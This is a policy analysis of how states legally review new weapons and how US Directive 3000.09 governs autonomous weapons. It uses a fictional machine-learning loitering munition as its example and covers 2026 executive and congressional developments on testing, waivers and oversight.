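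The United States has no central review office. Pentagon policy has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol, and in 2017 the requirement was in Directive 5000.01, the department's general policy on acquiring weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a regulation implementing it. An authorised Army attorney would therefore review the fictional munition. If the Navy later wanted the same munition, it would need its own legal opinion, though its lawyer could probably read the Army's first.

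The services also defined "weapon" differently. The Navy and Air Force definitions both left out launch platforms such as aircraft. If the munition's recogniser were installed in a reusable drone that drops bombs, a lawyer applying those definitions literally might review only the bomb, not the recogniser. Another rule probably prevents this, because the Pentagon told Boulanin and Verbruggen that acquiring any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system requires a legal review.

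British lawyers have less room for this kind of argument. The UK Ministry of Defence lists target acquisition equipment, data links and "software used for processing target data" among the things that need a legal review. A recogniser in an unarmed reconnaissance drone would seem to need one. When the lawyers decide that something, such as a new radio, needs no review, they record that decision too.

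Sweden puts technical experts on the reviewing body itself. Its delegation, which also dates from 1974, includes lawyers, doctors, military experts and arms engineers from two government agencies. It reviews two or three weapons a year, including some for the police and coast guard. Belgium's six-member commission also includes a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology.

Article 36, the British campaign group, complained in 2016 that known review teams consisted largely of lawyers and might lack the expertise to assess complex systems. This criticism fits Britain better than Sweden or Belgium, whose review bodies mix lawyers with other experts. An engineer on such a body can raise a problem that a lawyer would not know to ask about. But none of the bodies that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe reserves a seat for a specialist in machine learning or statistics. An expert on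 explosives may be no quicker than a lawyer to notice nine attacks on civilian vehicles near villages in test results with a 91% success rate.

### How test results reach the reviewer

British reviewers require the buying team to hand over all relevant documents as soon as they exist, including results from live firing and computer modelling. The reviewers list these documents in the footnotes of their legal opinion. This is useful because a reader with security clearance could check years later which trials the lawyer relied on and whether any of them took place near a village.

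But the footnotes can list only what the lawyer received. The team that wants to buy the weapon also confirms the lawyer's technical understanding, and the second lawyer probably works from the same documents. An honest buying team that never filmed buses would still confirm that the lawyer had described the tests accurately, even though the tests were inadequate.

American policy in 2017 generally did not specify what information the reviewing lawyer had to consider, except that the services had to supply data on how non-lethal weapons affect the human body. A lawyer reviewing a rubber bullet could therefore expect to receive such data, while one reviewing a learned recogniser might have to ask for evidence. The Pentagon said it tests weapons as "prudent military practice" and generally not because it thinks international law requires it. It also said that legal questions about targeting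 do not usually determine whether a weapon is lawful, although an inherently indiscriminate weapon is always prohibited. An American lawyer could therefore treat many of the munition's mistakes as a matter for commanders. Australia appears to take a broader view, since its release cites the Protocol's articles on proportionality and precautions alongside those on the weapon itself.

In Sweden, the agency that wants the weapon must make sure it has been properly tested. The delegation reviewing the weapon can ask for more testing if the results do not meet scientific criteria or are hard to interpret. It could reasonably do so for the munition, because only 40 of its 140 simulated attacks were near villages.

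The Dutch commission can ask the armed forces, the manufacturer or a research institute to run tests, and it sets the requirements for any tests the manufacturer runs. It never accepts a manufacturer's word that a weapon is lawful. It may rely on another government's assessment if that government explains its reasons or has a good record.

Dutch reviewers usually leave reliability to procurement officials but examine targeting problems themselves. The two are easy to separate for a shell, where failure to explode is a reliability problem and scattering too widely is a targeting problem. They are harder to separate for a munition that uses machine learning to recognise targets, which can dive into a bus because the recogniser chose wrongly, even though every part worked as built. If the lawyers treat this as a reliability problem and the procurement officials treat it as a targeting problem,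 nobody may examine it. Germany's rules make such a gap less likely, because its steering group normally receives a description of the weapon's actual effects, its reliability and the risks that remain when it is used properly.

The timing of a review also affects what evidence is available. In the Netherlands, *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (Staatscourant, 2014) puts the second consultation before the ministry asks manufacturers for quotes, because changing or cancelling a project later could lead to claims for damages. That works well for a shell already on the market. But a recogniser that a contractor will train for the buyer does not exist at that point, so it would need another review after training. Britain holds its third review when the finished equipment enters service, which is late enough to include its test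 results.

### What an opinion can stop or change

Whether an opinion is formally binding may matter less than it appears from the table. Belgium's commission only advises, but the armed forces usually follow its advice, and Norway's committee reports similar influence. If the Swedish delegation finds a weapon unlawful, it encourages the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use.

Most legal opinions probably attach conditions. By 2017 the Dutch commission had approved "only very few" weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Dutch conditions go into operating instructions or orders from the chief of defence, and they bind the whole armed forces. An American reviewer generally cannot impose conditions alone, but can recommend training or rules of engagement, which other officials then have to write and issue. If the Army's lawyer approved the munition only for use away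 from villages, a legislator would want to know whether anyone had turned that advice into an order.

The Dutch commission also warns officials early when it is heading towards a negative decision, so that they can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. A weapon can therefore be dropped without the commission issuing a negative opinion, which may partly explain why the campaigners found no evidence that a review had ever stopped a problematic weapon. This is only one country's practice, and it does not show how often officials withdraw requests.

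Several countries can speed up a review in an emergency. British lawyers will give an opinion orally if necessary and write it up afterwards. The Pentagon had no fast track for legal reviews in 2017, although it could shorten other parts of the acquisition process. The lawyer's reading time is unlikely to be the main delay in reviewing a machine learning weapon. Collecting winter footage, for example, takes a whole winter, and a lawyer who gives an opinion sooner must do so without that evidence.

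States' rules differ on what prompts another review after a weapon enters service. The Swiss rule applies when a modification alters performance, so it would cover a retrained recogniser whose error rate had changed. Australia's 2020 instruction covers "materially modified" weapons, although the department has since promised to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Sanders and Copeland had argued for such lifelong review in 2020. They also wanted legal review to inform weapon design, which might mean involving lawyers in state-funded research.

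Belgium's rule seems the most useful for the problem of the munition attacking combine harvesters. Its commission reconsiders its advice if new information emerges, even if nobody has modified the weapon. Crews' reports of attacks on harvesters would be enough to prompt this, provided someone sent them to the lawyers.

### How many states review their weapons

Nobody has a reliable count of the states that conduct legal reviews of weapons. In April 2016 the group Article 36 put the number with known review processes at fewer than 30. In December 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that "a very limited number" were known to have a formal mechanism, and a 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews. In 2024 Rain Liivoja wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* that only "a handful" appeared to carry them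 out.

These figures measure different things and depend on how much governments disclose, so they do not show that reviews are becoming less common. More recent news suggests the opposite. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for reviewers.

The number of states that conduct legal reviews also depends on what counts as a review. A state can have a procedure on paper that it rarely uses. Another may have no standing review body but still ask a lawyer before buying a weapon, as Switzerland did, though not systematically, before 2007. The United States has no single review mechanism, but its military services review their weapons. SIPRI's list includes only the nine countries whose procedures its researchers could describe from questionnaire answers, so it is not a full count of states that conduct reviews.

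A low count of states that review weapons may be less alarming for simple weapons. Liivoja points out that even basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough to recognise a banned anti-personnel mine. But reviewing an autonomous weapon requires close study of what it can do and how soldiers will use it, so the number of states able to review a machine learning weapon properly is probably smaller than any published count.

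### Advice from expert meetings

Governments have discussed these difficulties with each other for about a decade. SIPRI held a closed discussion in 2015 with France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. That autumn Britain hosted a forum at which fourteen states discussed their review practices, partly among themselves and partly with academics and arms companies.

Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) describes a SIPRI event in Geneva. The Swedish defence researcher Martin Hagström explained there that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions engineers built it for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside them. Hagström thought perfect predictability was impossible and recommended extensive testing and competent operators. Netta Goussac, then a Red Cross legal adviser, wanted reviewers to focus particularly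 on where soldiers would use the weapon. Reviewers need both pieces of advice because they have to compare the design space with the places where the army expects to fight.

The most detailed recommendations came from a meeting in Sydney in March 2023, whose origins Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). A survey of the written submissions to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. The survey produced 18 points for discussion, which the Sydney participants expanded into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

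The participants also identified problems that existing procedures handle badly. One is deciding what information a reviewer needs about the weapon's surroundings. Another is deciding where the review ends and a legal adviser's help to commanders begins, since the weapon's behaviour or its surroundings may change during an operation. For example, a reviewer may write the condition "not near villages", but someone in the field has to decide whether three farmhouses count as a village.

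In 2023 the UN group agreed that reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of target. It added only that exchanging good practices "could enhance" reviews. Liivoja attributes this mild wording to states' worries about military and commercial secrets.

The topics at a second Sydney meeting, in April 2024, included the role of industry. Goussac and Liivoja explain that the company that designed a weapon may hold extensive performance data that a legal review could use, but that contracts and property rights can hinder sharing it. They also compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product after the sale.

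The Army should settle these matters before it signs a contract for the munition. The contractor may have run thousands of simulated attacks and offered the Army only a ten-page summary. Once the Army depends on the contractor for updates, it will have less power to demand the individual results. The contract should probably also cover later versions of the recogniser. Otherwise, the lawyer may have good data only on a version that soldiers no longer use.

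### Published procedures and published opinions

Governments are much more willing to publish how they review weapons than what they conclude. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) reports that the Australian government considers a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons premature and emphasises legal reviews as a way to manage the legal risks. In 2018 Australia gave the UN expert group a paper explaining its review process. Its 2020 instruction became public through a freedom-of-information request, with most of the other pages removed as irrelevant. The instruction requires lawyers to review every new weapon, but does not include the results of any review.

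The UK Ministry of Defence says it stops there because reviews "inherently deal with classified material" about how weapons perform and how the armed forces use them. The Pentagon told Boulanin and Verbruggen that its review records are classified because they contain classified information and manufacturers' proprietary data, although a foreign buyer can receive some information from them. This answer is hard to reconcile with the US Army lawyer's statement in 2001 that most American review reports were unclassified. The Pentagon may have become stricter since then, or the two statements may have covered different records.

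Sweden is somewhat more open. Anyone can ask for the delegation's record of decisions and for documents that are not classified. New Zealand's records may also be available under its official information law.

The Netherlands publishes the opinions from its legal reviews. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the defence ministry's head of international law, describes how this began in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024). Until 2019 the ministry treated the opinions as sensitive, though it would share its work with other governments. The commission that writes them then reviewed all its past opinions and in 2020 advised the minister to release almost all of them, with some passages removed. It also recommended publishing new ones whenever possible.

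The published opinions are short and practical. One on the Dutch government's website approves a laser-guided rocket called the APKWS, provided that crews carefully make and check its settings when loading it (Rijksoverheid, 2022). A second approves the Excalibur guided artillery shell, subject to further health and environmental checks (Rijksoverheid, 2022). The reviewers concluded that the shell makes it easier to use artillery lawfully. A third covers a device that extends a shell's range, and the reviewers considered the added range irrelevant to the device's legality (Rijksoverheid, 2022). All three opinions name countries that already use the equipment and state that the text contains no classified or commercially confidential information.

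The reviewers can write such opinions partly because they use public evidence. For two types of cannon ammunition, *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), by the commission's working group (Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik), cites the defence press, a manufacturer's material and a public health article about metal fragments in veterans' bodies.

No government appears to have published a legal review of a weapon with learned or autonomous targeting. The Dutch opinions show that a government can publish its reviews, but they do not show what a published review of a weapon like the munition would look like.

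Boddens Hosang accepts three main reasons for withholding information: national security, relations with other states, and manufacturers' commercial interests. The second reason covers American export rules, which may restrict what a buyer can reveal about an American weapon. But he thinks governments should first check whether the information is already public. Armies display their weapons whenever they deploy them, and manufacturers advertise what the weapons can do. A government can also remove individual sentences, put the secret details in a classified annex, or let members of parliament read a document in confidence. He adds that publication helps other states that are reviewing the same weapon or setting up a review procedure.

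His argument is convincing for rockets and shells. It relies partly on a distinction between having a weapon, which is rarely secret, and the details of using it in a particular operation, which often are. He says reviews deal only with having the weapon. This distinction is harder to draw for a learned weapon, because the most important part of the opinion may be a list of places and conditions in which the weapon makes mistakes. An enemy gains nothing from a public statement that crews must check a rocket's settings, but it could use an announcement that the munition may not attack near villages, or over farmland at dusk, to decide where to park its tanks.

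A government could still publish the rest of the opinion, including the legal reasoning, the kinds of tests the reviewers examined and the fact that they imposed conditions, without revealing what those conditions were. The Dutch parliament could read the full list of conditions in confidence, but its members could not mention it in a public debate.

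## US policy on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon can still stop the fictional munition even if the Army's lawyer approves it, because US policy has a separate procedure for autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out that procedure. The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged and attributed the revision to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment.

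The directive is policy, not law, so the executive branch can change it without congressional approval. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no new text and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions guided manually by an operator, mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system.

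The directive excludes unarmed platforms, which matters most for learned recognisers. It would not cover an unarmed drone that uses the munition's recogniser to mark vehicles for artillery, and it also seems to leave out headquarters software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring in much of the software that the directive now leaves out. Just Security calls for updating the existing definitions rather than overhauling them.

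For weapons that the directive covers, the main question is who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, had "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

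A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank potential targets, decide when to fire, and guide the weapon to the target. A specific target group can be "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a particular model of tank or a general class such as "armoured vehicles".

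Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a known tank column behind a hill would qualify, but the same missile fired towards a busy road to find a target probably would not. An outsider could not determine the category by inspecting the missile alone, because it depends partly on how the crew uses the weapon.

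### Two versions of the munition

Suppose the manufacturer offers the Army two versions of the munition with the same airframe, warhead and recogniser. The area version still attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises inside the soldier's square. In the tap version, the recogniser draws boxes on the soldier's screen, and the munition dives only after the soldier taps one. If the radio link fails before the tap, this version lands and disarms.

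Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment) and not people
- similar supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
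- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which might include some jammers

The tap version is exempt from senior review because it is semi-autonomous. The area version needs review because it is autonomous and searching for tanks across sixteen square kilometres is not local defence. Using it to protect a base from a massed tank assault might come closer to the defensive exemption. But operators of an exempt defensive weapon must be able to intervene before it does unacceptable damage, and they cannot do so once the munition's link has failed.

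The tap version would gain an autonomous mode if the manufacturer added a line of code that made it attack on its own whenever the link dropped. It is less clear whether a munition with such a mode needs review if the Army does not plan to use the mode. The directive requires review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but its flow chart lets a weapon skip review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", so the answer could depend on the Army's intention. The same problem could arise with Anduril's Altius drone, which is advertised as having more autonomy than operators use.

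Before formal development and again before fielding, someone must record that a weapon qualifies for an exemption from senior review. A working group of Pentagon staff can advise on whether a weapon needs that review, but only when a service asks. The service that wants the weapon therefore has considerable influence over whether it is treated as exempt. Commanders need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

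The exemption covers only the senior review. Both versions still need a legal review and must meet the same testing rules under the directive. These requirements matter for the tap version because its recogniser still confuses combine harvesters with armoured vehicles at dusk, and a hurried soldier may tap the box.

### What the senior reviewers must verify

The area version now faces two decisions. The first comes before formal development, which starts at a formal decision called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. The second comes before fielding, which means allowing soldiers to use the weapon in operations and not just in tests or exercises. Calling the munition a prototype would not avoid the second decision, because the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use.

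| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have shown that they can |
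| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or ends them or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | Design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
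| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy for trained operators to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The area version would probably meet the requirements on time and area, because ordinary code enforces the square and the thirty-minute limit. The reviewers should have more trouble assessing risks to non-targets. At the first decision, the contractor may not have trained the recogniser, so they have only a design and a plan of use. By the second, the Army has its 140 simulated attacks, including nine on buses and lorries near villages, but the list for fielding has no separate item on non-targets. The officials could still raise the nine attacks under testing, where the required standard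 depends on the consequences of an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for using force against something that nobody meant to attack.

The directive sets no error rate with which officials could compare the test results. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and it requires the weapon's makers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. It adds that minimising failures does not mean never attacking. That is reasonable, since a munition with its threshold set at 1.0 would be very safe but useless. However, the directive leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable and does not require them to publish the figure they choose.

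The five ethical principles could cause a different difficulty. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Nobody can deactivate the area version after its link fails, so the reviewers would have to decide whether the time limit and automatic landing are good enough.

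The working group that supports these officials includes people from the offices for policy, research, acquisition, AI and operational testing, as well as lawyers and members of the Joint Staff. All of them must be federal employees or serving members of the US armed forces, so the group cannot include an academic statistician or an allied officer.

### Testing, and retesting after changes

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, regardless of how the service buys it or whether the Pentagon's operational test office oversees it. Engineers must carry out "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, including repeated cybersecurity tests. Testers must then run realistic developmental and operational tests and analyse any unexpected behaviour. The results should show that the weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", completes attacks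 within the intended time and area, and is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

An adaptive adversary facing the munition might park tanks under tractor sheds or cover lorries with painted panels. Testers who used only uncovered tanks in open fields would not have met the rule, however many attacks they ran.

The directive treats learned software slightly differently from the rest of a weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements, while the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on requirements and testing practices for AI. The department evidently saw that nobody can specify a target recogniser as precisely as a fuse. But the recogniser is the part of the munition most likely to mistake a civilian bus for a target, and the directive leaves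 its requirements to later guidance.

After the first round of operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse. The directive does not mention learning here, but its wording is broad enough to cover both retraining by engineers and a weapon that adjusts itself in service. The second case would be very hard to manage, because if a munition altered its own recogniser during a flight, nobody could test the new version before it attacked. The simplest way to comply would be to stop the model from changing in the field and retrain it only at a workshop.

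The more detailed retesting instructions suit hand-written software better than learned software. They concern a weapon's operating states and its "state transition matrix", a table of how it can move from one state to another. The munition might have five states: flying out, searching, tracking, diving and landing. Adding a mode that sends it home when the link drops would create a state and change the table, which under the directive may require new operational tests of the whole system. Retraining on 3,000 pictures of combine harvesters would change neither the states nor the table, only how often the munition goes from tracking to diving, and therefore the risk to farmers.

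So the harvester update needs retesting under the general rule, and how thorough the retest must be depends on what counts as a critical safety feature. If the term covers only the abort command and the disarming mechanism, the retrained munition could pass even if it mistakes more snow-covered lorries for tanks than before. A careful tester would count the ability to tell lorries from tanks as a safety feature, but no definition in the directive requires this.

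The directive also requires the service to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, even if no one has edited the system. Moving the munition from a desert to farmland, for example, should lead to new trials. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Quick reprogramming is useful when soldiers report a dangerous fault, but it also means frequent new versions, each of which needs testing.

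Senior officials must review a changed weapon again only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The harvester update probably would not require a new review, but a plan to use the munition in towns probably would. An outsider cannot judge either case without knowing the terms of the earlier approval. The written threshold for legal review is lower, since the services must ensure that lawyers review the intended "modification" of these weapons as well as their purchase.

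### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive is best known for requiring that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people read it that way, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without such approval, and much of the document is a procedure for approving these weapons.

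The confusion extends to the Pentagon. In June 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong if it means that a person approves each target. It could be right if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop, but then a soldier who launches the area version and loses contact with it a minute later would also be in the loop.

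Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a better explanation of the directive from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Sayler writes that the directive requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" forces will use a weapon, not manual control of it. For example, a person might study the surroundings and decide to launch the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

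With the area version, the soldier and the commander exercise nearly all of that judgment before launch, when they choose the square, the time limit and the moment to launch. They can choose well only if they know where the munition makes mistakes and what is inside the square. With the tap version, the soldier also judges each target. How well the soldier does this depends on the time available and on how far the soldier trusts the boxes, and testers would have to measure both.

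The word "appropriate" is flexible for a good reason. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a dozen incoming missiles, and requiring a tap for each could leave too little time to save the ship, while an attack on a parked tank doesn't need that speed. But because the directive gives no measure of how much judgment is enough, two groups of officials could look at the area version and reach opposite answers, and an outsider told that it "allows appropriate human judgment" would learn almost nothing about how it works.

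### Waivers

Any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews for "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last.

A waiver covers only the two approvals and the lists of things that the officials must verify. The waiver clause does not mention the parts of the directive that contain the testing rules and the services' duty to arrange legal reviews. If the Deputy Secretary waived the approvals for the area version during a war, the Army would still have to test it and have a lawyer review it.

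Senior officials outside the Army no longer have to look at the results before the Army fields the weapon. This is a serious loss, because the Army wants the weapon, runs most of the tests and employs the lawyer. Those officials might be the first to notice that only 40 of the 140 simulated attacks took place near villages.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. The department must then review it every year. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

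The memorandum says little about what the update should change. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities, "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An official could use the first provision to justify fewer reviews, or the second to justify stricter tests.

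The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the munition, that would mean performing tolerably in snow even if the Army had approved it only for summer. Few learned recognisers could be guaranteed to do this. If the Pentagon adopted the definition for weapons, testers would have to run trials in conditions where nobody plans to use them.

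Two other documents may affect the evidence for a weapon without becoming public. The White House ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", also within 90 days. The order does not tie the annex to Directive 3000.09, and outsiders cannot tell whether it covers weapons. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Two White House officials review these methods, and the government publishes them only "where appropriate". If the methods were published, outsiders could learn what a test should include, even if every result stayed secret.

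The memorandum also seeks to prevent any company from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. A contract clause to this effect would stop the munition's manufacturer from retraining the recogniser without telling the government, and would give testers notice of new versions.

The September deadline has passed, and the Pentagon may have missed it or may have finished the update without publishing it. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, which is consistent with a missed deadline. The memorandum does not require publication, but the Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release, so withholding its successor would be a marked change.

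Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a single command for its drone forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. Under the directive, the duty to test weapons and submit them for review falls mainly to the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies, while other combatant commanders' duties mostly concern how weapons are used. If the new command buys its own weapons, an updated directive should specify whether it must also test them and submit them for review.

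Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, tried to find out what the Pentagon was planning. In a letter to the defence secretary dated 12 June 2026, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers within two weeks. They concerned:

1. how the update would prevent autonomous weapons, or targeting software, from attacking American troops
2. whether adversaries might exploit accidents to get US forces expelled from allied territory, and any Pentagon assessment of this
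3. how the department would balance speed against the danger of enemies manipulating the weapons
4. what protects civilians in countries that host US forces
5. whether and how often the department briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory
6. who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm

The senator had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. Its questions are mostly about safeguards and plans, so a general statement that weapons undergo "rigorous testing" could pass as an answer to several of them. It would be harder to give such a vague answer to a question about how many weapons had been through senior review and how many the officials had rejected.

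### What Congress must receive

Congress has added reporting duties in three successive annual defence acts, as Basumallik and colleagues recount. All three send information to the congressional defence committees:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with an explanation of the reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
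- The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days after the Pentagon issues a waiver.

If the Pentagon has already updated the directive, members of these committees should therefore have had a briefing or be due one soon, even if the public has not seen the update.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the waiver rule. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to what the annual reports must cover. A committee member could use the reports to check whether the munition had a legal review, but the public has no such means.

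A notice need not include error rates or test conditions. If the area version received a waiver, the committees might read that the Army urgently needed "a loitering munition for use against armoured vehicles" for twelve months. They would have to ask separately about the attacks near villages. Basumallik and colleagues also note that nobody has to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They recommend requiring notice of extensions, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

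The notice rule also depends on the directive continuing to require senior review. The rule applies to any successor directive, but if an update exempted weapons like the area version from that review, no waiver would be needed and the committees would receive no notice. They would have to learn of the change from the briefing that the 2024 law requires.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished drafting on 10 June 2026, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee mostly followed a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted the language. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize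 uses" of the technologies the text covers.

The bill would write testing criteria and the existing review process into law, so a future defence secretary could not drop the process by issuing a new directive. It would require the operational test office to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, even though the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

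The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack, and that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control. NOTUS reports that the text does not detail what human judgment would look like. That is fair, since an abort button does not guarantee that anyone has time to think. Still, the required features would be easier to check than the phrase alone. The area version might fail on a strict reading, because nobody can take manual control after the link drops.

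Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. For the munition, a useful record would contain the camera frames, the boxes and scores, the threshold and the version of the recogniser. Investigators could then see, for example, that the munition attacked a bus after scoring it 0.91 for twenty frames, but not why the recogniser gave it that score. Because the munition destroys itself when it attacks, it would have to transmit the record before impact. If it had lost its link, the record would be lost too.

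The committee also wants "a centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, 2026), which would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Reports of near misses are especially useful for a learned weapon. If soldiers in three units abort attacks on harvesters, each unit may think its own case is an oddity, but someone who reads all three reports could see a pattern. According to NOTUS, the bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

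The Senate text does not deal with waivers. Basumallik and colleagues think this leaves it unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant them once the review is law. They suggest that Congress might preserve some power to waive the rules, and make the provisions expire after a year or two so that legislators have to revisit them. The House committee's less detailed version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

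None of this appears to be law yet. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate bill, S. 4784, failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against; it needed 60 votes. Senators moved to take up the bill again on 27 July. In November, a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its bill number, which suggests it was pending. The House has its own bill, H.R. 8800, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it.

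### Careful fielding or easy exceptions

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive is designed to ensure the department can field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". The text gives some support to this, since it requires senior officials to review a weapon's design before most of the money is spent and to review the weapon again once there are test results. Weapons that don't go through this review still need testing and a lawyer's approval.

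Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the 2026 update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is sound for friendly troops, since no army wants a munition that attacks its own tanks, but weaker for civilians. A commander short of weapons may prefer a munition that finds more enemy tanks even if it also hits more buses, and the threshold in the code allows that tradeoff.

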